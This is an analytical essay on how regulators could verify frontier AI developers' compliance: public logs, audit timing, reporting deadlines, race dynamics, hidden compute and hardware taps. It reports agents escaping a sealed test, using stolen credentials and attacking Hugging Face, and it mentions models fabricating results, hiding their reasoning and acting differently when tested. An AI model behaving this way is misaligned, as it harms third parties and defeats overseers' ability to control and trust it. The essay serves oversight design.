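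A public log might have made the biggest difference, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. OpenAI says that the monitoring software it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Outsiders could have run similar software on a public log. Hugging Face would also have had good reason to search the log for its own name, as website owners do with certificate logs. An agent had used someone's exposed Hugging Face password token as early as 13 May. Even if everyone had missed the warnings, Hugging Face could have searched the log on 13 July and perhaps identified the attacker that day instead of a week later.

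But from 11 July the agents' message board also contained working credentials for Hugging Face's systems, and publishing the log immediately would have exposed them to any criminal reading it. Someone would have had to spot the credentials before publication to withhold them until Hugging Face could cancel them.

OpenAI's main problem was that staff saw warnings but did not grasp how serious they were. Its new procedure addresses this more directly than any outside check could. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its software flags worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A yearly auditor could not react that fast, and members of the public reading a log could not stop the activity. Outsiders could still check whether the company follows the procedure, and a regulator could ask for a copy of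 every severe alert as it happens.

### Reporting deadlines

Some legislatures have tried to shorten the delay by requiring developers to report their own safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that takes two months to notice a problem can still report it on time.

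In the Hugging Face case, the choice of starting point would have mattered at least as much as the length of the deadline.

| Event that starts the clock | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Staff find that agents control Artifactory, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

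If the reporting period had started on 5 July, a report would have been due three days before the break-in under a 72-hour deadline, or nine days after it under a 15-day deadline. If the period had started on 20 July, the public would not have learned of the incident sooner under either deadline, because OpenAI disclosed it the next day.

The earlier events probably would not have counted as critical incidents. California's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and before 11 July the agents had damaged little except OpenAI's own server. Breaking one of the two sample rules would not normally count either, so a government that adopted those rules would need to write a separate duty to report violations.

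Reports of near misses would give officials more warning. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has collected 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users did not want, escaped from a test or fabricated results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved. The investigators at OpenAI could not run the main model in the attack.

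If the deadline is short, the first report will be incomplete. Hugging Face, for example, could not name the attacker in its first report. The law could require a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account later. It could also list events that always require a notice, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test or gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it. Under that rule, staff would have had to report what they saw on 26 May and 5 July even if they thought it was harmless.

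## What developers do when they know the date of the next check

A developer that knows when auditors will arrive can plan around them in three ways. It can do forbidden or risky work just after a check, when it has the longest time before the next one. It can tidy up just before a check, so that auditors see better practices than usual. Or it can rush to finish a project before a check can stop it. A remedy for one strategy may not address the others.

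| Behaviour | Under Rule 1, the 20% compute cap | Under Rule 2, the chain-of-thought rule | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule just after a check | Use 35% of compute for research for three months, then go back to 20% | Train a model on its chain of thought, learn from the experiment and delete the model | Surprise checks, or records of the whole period |
| Tidying up just before a check | Move chips to customer work for the week of the audit | Restore a grader that reads only final answers | Averages and old records instead of a snapshot |
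| Rushing to finish before a check | Use extra compute to complete a large run early | Skip the test of what the grader reads, to save time | A check before anyone may use the model |

Violations of Rule 1 are easier to hide before a scheduled check, because a developer can stop a training job, give the chips to customers for a week and then resume the job. But a model that has learned to hide its reasoning will keep hiding it after engineers repair the grader. Auditors could still miss this violation if they looked only at the grader in use during the week of the check, so they need the code from the time of training.

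### When to announce a check

In 2006, the economist Edward Lazear studied whether police should reveal where they will watch for speeding drivers. He concluded that checks should be predictable when monitoring is very costly and random otherwise, according to *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020).

Suppose breaking a rule earns a developer $50 million a month, and an inspector who visits during a violation can fine it $500 million. With one surprise visit a year, the chance of a visit in any given month is about 8%, so the expected fine is about $42 million a month and the developer profits by breaking the rule all year. If the regulator instead announces that the visit will be in June, the developer will at least comply in June. With two surprise visits a year, the expected fine rises to about $83 million a month, and the developer does best to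 comply all year.

A regulator that can't make enough surprise visits to deter violations should therefore announce its visits and time them for when compliance matters most. For Rule 2, that would be just before a new model gets access to the company's internal systems.

### A three-month violation

Suppose a violation lasts three months and leaves no trace. If the only check comes on the same date every year, the developer can start the day after and will certainly escape. Now suppose the checks come at random, averaging one a year, with the same chance at every moment. The probability that no check falls within a quarter of a year is e^(−0.25), or about 78%, so the probability of catching the violation is:

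1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 22%

An average of four random checks a year would raise this to 63%, and 12 would raise it to 95%. These figures assume that a check always catches a violation under way. The average-delay formula in the previous section allowed for checks that miss violations, but it assumed that violations start at random times, whereas here the developer chooses when to start.

Fixed checks sometimes work better than random ones. Fixed checks every two months would always catch a violation lasting three months, while random checks averaging six a year would catch it only 78% of the time. If officials know that a violation must last at least three months to be worthwhile, they can schedule checks less than three months apart. Random checks are more useful when violations can be short or the budget allows only a few visits.

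A 22% chance of getting caught deters a developer only if the penalty is more than about 4.5 times what the developer gains from the violation. If Illinois made surprise checks and could fine a first offender at most $1 million, the expected fine would be at most about $221,000. Anthropic spent that much on compute every six or seven minutes in the first half of 2026.

If officials make exactly one surprise visit each calendar year, a developer visited in March will know that no other visit will come until January at the earliest. Checks that are equally likely at every moment avoid this problem, though some years will have none and others two or three. Officials might prefer the yearly visit because it is easier to staff.

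### Random inspections or scheduled reviews

Varas and colleagues model a regulator that wants a firm to keep its quality high. Quality changes partly by chance, but the firm's effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public thinks well of it. Each inspection costs the regulator money and publicly reveals the firm's current quality.

If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, because scheduled reviews give the firm a strong incentive to make an effort beforehand but a weak one just afterwards. If the regulator mainly wants information, scheduled reviews are better, because a random inspection may come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn.

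When both aims matter, Varas and colleagues recommend a mixture. After inspecting a firm, the regulator leaves it alone for a fixed period, then inspects some firms at once and subjects the rest to random inspections. Such a break would suit reviews of a developer's governance, which changes slowly. It would be a mistake under Rule 2, because the developer could complete several short training runs during the break. Varas and colleagues also leave out fines, and they expect adding direct financial incentives would favour scheduled reviews.

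Ball (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, considers an employee on a long project who may secretly shirk. Periodic inspections work best if the employee's effort mainly brings breakthroughs sooner, while random inspections work best if that effort mainly delays breakdowns. Following a safety rule mostly serves to prevent breakdowns, so this result also favours random checks for the two sample rules.

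The case for scheduled checks is stronger if a developer is supposed to report its own violations. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a firm that can fall out of compliance through bad luck as well as lack of effort. It finds that compliance is highest when the regulator inspects at fixed intervals and suspends inspections while the firm is reporting a violation. A developer that accidentally trains on the chain of thought fits this model well, but one that broke the rule deliberately would not report it.

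### Unpredictable questions on a predictable date

Auditors who arrive on a known date can still surprise the developer with their choice of what to examine. Suppose a developer records what its chips are doing every hour and immediately publishes a hash of each record. If the auditors pick ten of the year's 8,760 hours at random, they have a 94% chance of picking at least one hour from a three-month violation.

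This is much better than the 22% from one random visit a year, and nobody has to travel at short notice. A violation that lasted one day would still have a 97% chance of going undetected, so the auditors would need software to search all the records for anything that brief. The method also depends on the developer having made accurate records in the first place.

Unannounced visits are still useful for finding things that no record shows, such as a room of undeclared chips. A government can give its auditors a legal right to visit without warning, but inspectors who depend on a developer's consent usually have to arrange a date, unless they already work on site.

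### Air pollution on unwatched days

Air pollution monitoring in the United States provides good field evidence that people tidy up for checks they know are coming. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particle pollution on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates for the coming year. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on measured and unmeasured days. Hardly anything else in a county repeats every six days, so a regular difference would suggest that people were responding to the monitoring schedule.

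Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on measured days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The reduction exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had approached the legal limit, and was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean. Zou found no reduction around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a site retired a monitor that ran one day in six.

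Polluters mostly cut back on measured days and did not move the pollution to other days. Local governments may have helped coordinate the cuts. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running.

An AI developer could probably respond to a known schedule more strongly than a county does, because a single company controls all its chips. A county's air depends on many factories and drivers, most of whom have no reason to check the EPA's monitoring schedule. Large differences between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity. A developer that can switch chips between research and customers has similar flexibility. But the 1.6% figure comes from brief cutbacks in a six-day cycle, so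 a regulator can't use it to estimate how much a developer would change its behaviour around an annual audit.

The pattern near the legal limit is more useful. Under Rule 1, auditors should examine a developer that reports 19% more closely than one that reports 10%. They could also repeat Zou's test by comparing the research share in weeks when they were on site with the share in other weeks.

Continuous monitoring may cost less than regulators expect. The EPA estimated in 1993 that running a monitoring site cost about $21,000 a year if it took measurements once every six days and $41,000 if it took them daily, so about twice the money bought six times as many measurements. Frequent readings might add even less to the cost of compute meters, since software can read them without anyone visiting to change a filter.

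Operators can interrupt a monitor that is supposed to run continuously when its readings might look bad. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 pollution monitors went offline more often when local governments issued air quality alerts. They found suspicious clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days. A public log of AI research would have a similar weakness if the developer could choose when to interrupt it. The log should therefore show when every outage starts and ends, so that readers can see what the developer was doing just before and after.

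### Banks at the end of the quarter

Banks have similarly made their accounts look better on reporting dates. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, a court-appointed examiner found that it had used a transaction called Repo 105 to take about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet for a few days around the end of that year's second quarter. This let Lehman report net leverage, a measure of its assets relative to its capital, of 12.1 instead of 13.9.

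Other banks did this too. The economist Benjamin Munyan found in 2015 that non-US banks cut their borrowing in one US market for short-term loans by an average of $170 billion at the end of each quarter. Many of these banks reported their leverage on the last day of the quarter. US banks had less to gain from a one-day change because they had to report averages.

This applies to Rule 1 more directly than the pollution study does, because a developer can reassign chips about as quickly as a bank can repay a short-term loan. A cap that applied only on the day of the audit would encourage the same behaviour. If the cap applied to the average over 90 days, a developer that used 35% for the first 45 days would have to average at most 5% over the remaining 45. Averaging would not help with Rule 2, because even a single forbidden run is a violation.

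### Rushing to finish

These studies offer little evidence about whether developers would rush to finish a model before a check, because a factory gains nothing by polluting early. A developer can gain a great deal by finishing early, because it can then use the model and officials may find it hard to undo what the model has learned.

Suppose a forbidden project would normally take six months, and an audit that would stop it is due in just over four. Speeding up to finish in four months would turn certain failure into certain success. If checks instead came at random, averaging one a year, speeding up would raise the developer's chance of finishing before a check only from 61% to 72%, so it would have much less reason to hurry. A new law that takes effect on an announced date creates the same incentive to hurry as a fixed audit.

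Engineers in a hurry may skip safety tests or fail to notice that a grader is reading the chain of thought. A check before first use would suit Rule 2 and also remove most of the reason to hurry, because finishing early would only get the model into the queue sooner. The auditors would also need a deadline, since an expensive model waiting for approval puts pressure on them to approve it.

### Neuralese and the motive to race

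Competition also makes developers hurry, whether or not an audit is coming. The AI Futures Project argues that a public log would weaken this motive. In its view, a company's main protection against competitors is its better algorithms, and publishing them would remove that protection.

Its example is neuralese, reasoning that people cannot read. Many researchers would regret losing readable chains of thought, but each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a rival does. With a public log, a company could see that nobody else was making a serious attempt, and if it made one itself, its rivals would immediately share the benefit. The group thinks companies would again have a reason to pursue neuralese if only government auditors could see the research. A company that had already started might try to persuade the auditors that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounds.

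This argument works only if rivals can copy the method quickly. Suppose neuralese costs $100 million to develop and earns a company an extra $30 million a month until rivals have it too. If the company keeps the method secret for a year, it earns $360 million. If rivals match it two months after reading the log, it earns $60 million and would do better not to start. But if they need four months because they have to train new models, it earns $120 million and still makes a profit.

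Rivals would have the published code but not the leader's weights, chips or private training data, so a leader could keep some advantage.

Once somebody had made neuralese work, publication could also spread the method to companies that would never have paid for the research. A log might discourage the first attempt, but governments would still need a rule against using neuralese and a way to enforce it.

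### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

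A second number, enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At 0.5, it is halfway between a disaster and winning. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
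|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Today's developers know a good deal about their own capability, so the effect of a public log is roughly the change between the last two columns. In the second row, publication raises the risk from 33% to 42%, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In the third row, where the teams mind losing less, publication lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. The model therefore gives no general reason to keep progress secret from rivals.

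In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck, so a team that is slightly behind may still win. They find that public information is less risky than private information unless even a small lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. Much of frontier AI development fits that description, which is a reason to take seriously the danger that public information would lead close rivals to cut safety.

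### When rivals can see each other and respond

In both of these models, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the danger begins when the leading AI model gets ahead of it. If each company sees the other's new AI models only after a delay, either can race in secret during that time. For example, if the safe pace is half of full speed and the delay is six months, a cheating company can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts.

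When the risk of disaster is moderate, the companies can hold each other to the safe pace only if this delay is short enough. When the risk is low, they cannot keep to that pace whatever the delay, and when it is high, they can keep to it whatever the delay. The companies may also all race, however short the delay, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's staff, could shorten the delay. A restricted inspection might therefore do the same without publishing any algorithms, if the inspectors could tell rivals how fast each company was moving.

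Faster detection can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies companies that can stop for good but learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. If the delay is very long, the companies can end up racing forever, because one that stops loses ground while its rival carries on. If the delay is shorter but the companies barely trust each other, each may prefer to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, in which case neither stops.

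In one of the model's numerical examples, each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. If the unit of time is a year, an agreement to stop together can hold when detection takes more than about 28 months on average, but fails when it takes between about seven and 28 months. Stopping becomes possible again when detection takes less than about seven months. The parameters are illustrative, but the example shows that a modest improvement in monitoring could make an agreement harder to keep.

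The disagreement about public logs comes largely from different assumptions about what rivals learn and what they can do about it.

| Work | What rivals learn | Can they respond during the race? | Does a lead last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's proposal | Algorithms and progress | Yes | Not for long, because rivals copy the algorithms |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability | No | The highest score wins the race |
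| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability | No | A small lead may or may not win the race |
| Fudenberg and Koh on changing speed | The other company's progress, after a delay | Yes | Yes, unless the rival catches up |
| Fudenberg and Koh on stopping for good | Whether the other company has stopped, after a delay | Yes | Yes, if the rival has stopped |

Only the AI Futures Project assumes that rivals get the leader's methods as well as news of its progress. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on races between great powers, says that a leader can sometimes avert a race by sharing other discoveries with a rival that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. A public log would give those discoveries away, so a government that wanted that promise in return would have to get it first.

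The AI Futures Project's argument is strongest for a technique like neuralese, if rivals can copy it quickly and somebody can punish its use. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues applies better to a race in which the first company to reach some capability would win permanently. To reduce that danger, a government could publish grading code and safety records at once but hold back test results that show how capable each unfinished model is. However, companies that rely on each other's restraint need those results to see whether a rival is speeding up, so holding them back makes sense only if a government is enforcing the limit itself.

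## What each method leaves unseen

Officials can miss a violation in four ways, however well they time their checks. A developer may work at a site it never declared. Machines at a declared site may do work that nobody recorded. Some records may go unread. And some things that matter are in no record, such as people's intentions, their private conversations and the ideas they haven't written down.

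| Gap | Periodic government audit | Restricted inspection | Real-time public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites | Officials can search if the law lets them question chip sellers, landlords and power companies | Usually outside the agreed terms | Not covered, since only declared sites feed the log |
| Unrecorded activity | Auditors can compare logs with meters and bills, often months later | Inspectors who work on site may notice it, but short-term visitors probably won't | Covered only if independent devices do the recording |
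| Unread records | Auditors read a sample | Inspectors read what the terms allow, often to answer questions fixed in advance | Anyone can read them, but nobody has to |
| Matters no record contains | Auditors can interview staff, in some cases with penalties for lying | Inspectors can talk to the staff the developer lets them meet | Almost nothing |

A public log of declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones, however detailed it is. A country with a complete log would still need customs officers and inspectors to look for chips that never reached a declared site.

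### Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites

Iraq hid a large nuclear weapons programme from regular inspections until 1991. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, but in practice the inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared, mostly reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. They visited about twice a year and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was building machines to enrich uranium at Tarmiya and other undeclared sites. It did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not routinely enter.

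The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere if it had grounds for suspicion, but it had never used this power to look for an undeclared site. After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council made Iraq accept much more intrusive inspections, which uncovered the main enrichment effort within months.

In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing inspection agreements. A country that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building at a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for uranium particles, which enrichment leaves behind and which are very hard to clean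 up. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

An AI agreement could copy the wider declarations and the right to visit at short notice, but dust tests have no good equivalent. A chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a year of answering customers' questions, so inspectors who reached a hidden data centre late might find only wiped machines. That makes it more important to know beforehand where the chips are.

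### How much compute could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project's figures imply that about 99% of the world's AI compute is in places that governments could find and declare. Astral Codex Ten explains the reasoning. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so the United States and China could control where new ones go. Most existing chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through manufacturers' customer records. The search would miss an estimated 1.5%, but the AI Futures Project thinks a cheating country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it.

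The group's single figure comes with a wide range. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, so the group sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the group's policies competently. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain.

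A small share can be a lot of hardware. According to the same comment, the median estimate was equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, 15 times as many as the developer in the earlier audit example had.

Customer records may also be too unreliable for the estimate. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips and could declare them under a deal. But if Nvidia's records list the buyer as a trading company in another country, an American investigator can't use those records to check whether China has declared everything.

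A covert project could also spread its chips across many buildings. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained on about 20 separate groups of machines that exchanged compressed updates only once every 30 steps. The model is far below the frontier, and nobody knows how well the method would work with thousands of groups. But if algorithms keep improving, the same number of hidden chips will be able to train more capable models each year.

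*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats chip tracking as crucial because all AI development depends on chips. Governments also need ways to search without the suspect's help. Wasil and colleagues include remote sensing among their methods for finding unauthorised data centres, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants intelligence agencies to develop their own means of monitoring compute.

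Gaps in a public log might occasionally be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and concluded that the work had become secret. Readers of an AI log might similarly notice that a well-known research team had stopped running experiments. They would have reason to suspect hidden work, but they would not know where to inspect.

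### Recording the traffic on a data centre's cables

At a declared site, a developer can hide work by leaving it out of the log, and hashes cannot supply a missing entry. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore propose recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre, whether or not the developer reports it. Their method, combined with the later checks it is meant to feed, would work like this:

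1. Guards and inspectors make sure that all data enters and leaves through known cables.
2. A device on each cable, called a network tap, calculates a hash of every piece of data that passes.
3. The auditor receives the hashes, which reveal nothing useful about the data. The developer stores the originals.
4. Later, the auditor picks some hashes and demands the originals. The developer sends them to an isolated computing facility, which checks that they match.
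5. The facility repeats the declared work, for example by giving the declared model the same prompt, and reports only whether the result is the same.

If the developer had faked 1% of the data, 300 random demands would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one fake. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that this makes a developer that cheats in secret, and so must never be caught, much easier to stop than an open attacker, who can keep trying after a failure.

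Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The auditor worries that the developer will hide messages in ordinary traffic, for example by varying the timing of the data or filling in unused parts of its address labels. The device evens out the timing and overwrites those parts with random numbers. Both sides help generate the numbers, so neither can use them as a code. The developer worries that the device will leak secrets to the auditor. A simple piece of optical glass splits the light on the outgoing cable and gives the developer a copy of everything the auditor receives, so the developer can check that only hashes are leaving.

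The developer would have to keep the originals for as long as the agreement required. Services that send answers to customers word by word add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, according to Cankaya and colleagues. At a million tokens a second, that comes to about 17 terabytes a day, or 6.3 petabytes a year. A large developer could afford the storage, but some files would inevitably be lost or damaged. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. The agreement would soon collapse if every faulty disk counted as cheating, but a developer could hide cheating by blaming faulty disks if such failures were always excused.

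The taps that Cankaya and colleagues describe would be on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. A developer could still run a forbidden job inside, but would find it hard to get the results out unnoticed. To see the job itself, auditors would also need taps on the cables between the machines.

### What engineers had built by late 2026

| Part of the system | Position by late 2026 |
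|---|---|
| Splitting optical signals and hashing data | Established technology |
| Removing hidden messages from network traffic | Researchers had built prototypes, including one that used ordinary network switches |
| A device that combines these functions for an AI data centre | A published design; Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months |
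| Repeating AI training exactly | DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, two AI developers, reportedly used suitable software; Thinking Machines reported a cost of about 5% in speed |
| Proving that a rack of machines has been wiped | A first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped |
| The whole system in a frontier data centre | Still a proposal |

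Without memory wipes, machines meant to serve customers could keep a secretly trained model in memory and improve it a little each day. At 24 hours per wipe, a data centre that wiped its machines weekly would lose a seventh of its working time.

In 2026 IFP was still recommending that the United States develop prototypes and build a fully verifiable data centre. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology would take one or two years to get ready, while Harack and colleagues allowed about five years for verification between states. The shorter estimate seems plausible for building a working device, but testing the device against a hostile government's engineers and installing it throughout two countries would probably take longer.

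### The reading load

Even a complete record helps only if someone reads it. The AI Futures Project's bandwidth limit would let at most 86.4 gigabytes a day leave a research site, or 86.4 billion characters if all of it were plain text at one byte per character. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 720,000 characters, counting six per word with the space. Reading everything would therefore take 120,000 people working seven days a week. The entire staff of the EU's AI Office, roughly 125 people, could read about 0.1% of it.

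Most of the text would never leave the site. The 10,000-chip site in the earlier example would generate 40 times as much, enough for 4.8 million readers.

AI models would have to do most of the reading. Suppose a model can read a million tokens for $1, at four characters per token. Reading the text that leaves the site would cost about $21,600 a day, and reading the text generated inside it would cost $864,000 a day, or $315 million a year. That is a lot for a regulator but little for an industry that spends many billions on compute. A single reading may not be enough, though. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 worth of AI analysis on just one incident.

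People would still have to check what the AI readers flagged, even if the readers could be trusted. Suppose the text leaving the site is divided into records of 10,000 tokens, which makes 2.16 million records a day. If the AI wrongly flags one record in a thousand, people will have 2,160 false alarms to examine every day. At half an hour each, that is full-time work for 135 people. Cutting the error rate to one in 10,000 would reduce the number of people needed to about 14.

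Sampling works when a violation leaves many traces. If one record in a thousand contains a sign of it, a random sample of 3,000 records has a 95% chance of including at least one. Eight people could read that many in about a month. If only one of the day's records contains a sign, a sample of that size has about a one-in-700 chance of including it.

Records can also go unread because the people with access don't want to look. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes a scenario in which American companies train a political bias into their models. Government auditors might be too busy to notice, or might notice and not mind because they share the bias. A public log has an advantage over a private feed, where one government decides what to read, because people with the opposite politics could search the same records.

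### What people know but do not write down

Iraq had also planned to misuse material that the inspectors had counted correctly. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel. The inspectors could not have learned of this plan from their records of how much fuel Iraq had.

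An AI developer's managers could likewise agree in person to start a covert project and send instructions through people they trust. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, warn that even if a company regularly published its compute use, its executives could lie or its staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. They still expect a publication requirement to help, because a chief executive who has to answer for the figures will want to know whether they are true.

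Auditors and inspectors can ask people what they know, which readers of a log cannot do. Officials who can penalise lying and protect employees who come forward have the best chance of getting honest answers. A public log might increase this advantage, because researchers who know that competitors and journalists will read every message may discuss awkward results in person.

Ideas are even harder to track. A log might show that a researcher who later joined a covert project had read about a training method, but it would also show that thousands of other people had read about it.

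### The gaps under the two sample rules

| Gap | Rule 1, the 20% compute cap | Rule 2, the chain-of-thought rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites | A small hidden site makes little difference to the share | A small hidden site may be enough for a violation |
| Unrecorded activity | Power and network readings can show that chips were busy | The same readings fit a legal run and a forbidden one |
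| Unread records | A few totals, plus a sample of jobs | Possibly one line in a grading program |
| Matters no record contains | The purpose of some work | Whether a violation was deliberate |

Suppose a developer uses 20,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for research, along with all 1,500 of its hidden chips. Its true research share is 21,500 out of 101,500, or 21.2%. A government could probably tolerate that under Rule 1. But 1,500 chips are plenty for a short training run that penalises a model for mentioning cheating in its chain of thought. The developer could then bring the model to a declared site, unless officials barred models that had no training record.

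Chip counts, electricity readings and slow connections at customer sites can provide most of the evidence for Rule 1. The remaining problem is mostly how jobs are labelled. Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, propose that companies log every job with its owner, chips, code and data, and publish the totals perhaps every two weeks. They judge that this basic version would not withstand serious pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer reporting 20% might be using 26%.

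They are especially worried about two kinds of evasion that need no outright lie: moving work to compute outside the company's accounts, and putting work that makes models more capable in another category. To expose this mislabelling, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects from that other category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the category's compute, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If they used 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. Readers would also have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

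Hardware readings cannot show whether a developer followed Rule 2, but taps on the cables between machines could provide some of the missing evidence. If the model and the grader ran on different machines, the model's transcript would have to travel along a cable between them. An auditor could later demand the original data and check whether it included the chain of thought. A developer could avoid this check by running both on the same machine. The auditor would then have to fall back on examining the code and rerunning part of the training.

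## How the people checking can be misled

A checker who has the right record can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The developer may have supplied false evidence, or true evidence selected to make the developer look good. The checker may not understand the evidence, or may benefit from ignoring it. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

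For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official pollution tests but exceeded the limits on the road. In September 2015, the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, said that software in the cars detected official tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, this affected roughly 482,000 cars, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The officials had measured emissions correctly but wrongly assumed that the cars ran the same way after the test.

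Outside researchers found the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired a team at West Virginia University, which tested three diesel cars with portable instruments (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the roads and instruments probably didn't cause the Volkswagens' high readings.

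The team had not set out to catch a fraud. A later presentation by the university's engine research centre (CAFEE, 2019) put the project's award at about $69,000 and noted that "serendipity played a major role". The researchers could show that the cars polluted too much, but they lacked CARB's power to make Volkswagen explain why. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. It admitted to the software only in September 2015, sixteen months after the researchers' report, when regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models.

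An audit of a frontier developer has the same weakness if the auditors always run a known set of tests. They should also collect evidence in conditions the developer did not arrange, such as records of a model's everyday work. Inspectors who are allowed to see only an agreed demonstration can't collect this kind of evidence. Readers of a public log can, but they would still need a regulator with the power to demand an explanation.

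### Selective evidence

A developer can mislead auditors without falsifying any records, by handing over only the most favorable ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of trials. If the developer tests it 20 times, there is a 12% chance that all 20 trials will be clean. If the developer runs ten sets of 20 trials and hands over only the best set, the chance that the auditors receive a clean set rises to 73%.

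Auditors can prevent this by fixing the number of trials beforehand, or by requiring the developer to log every trial, including those it discards. A public log would automatically record every trial conducted at a research site.

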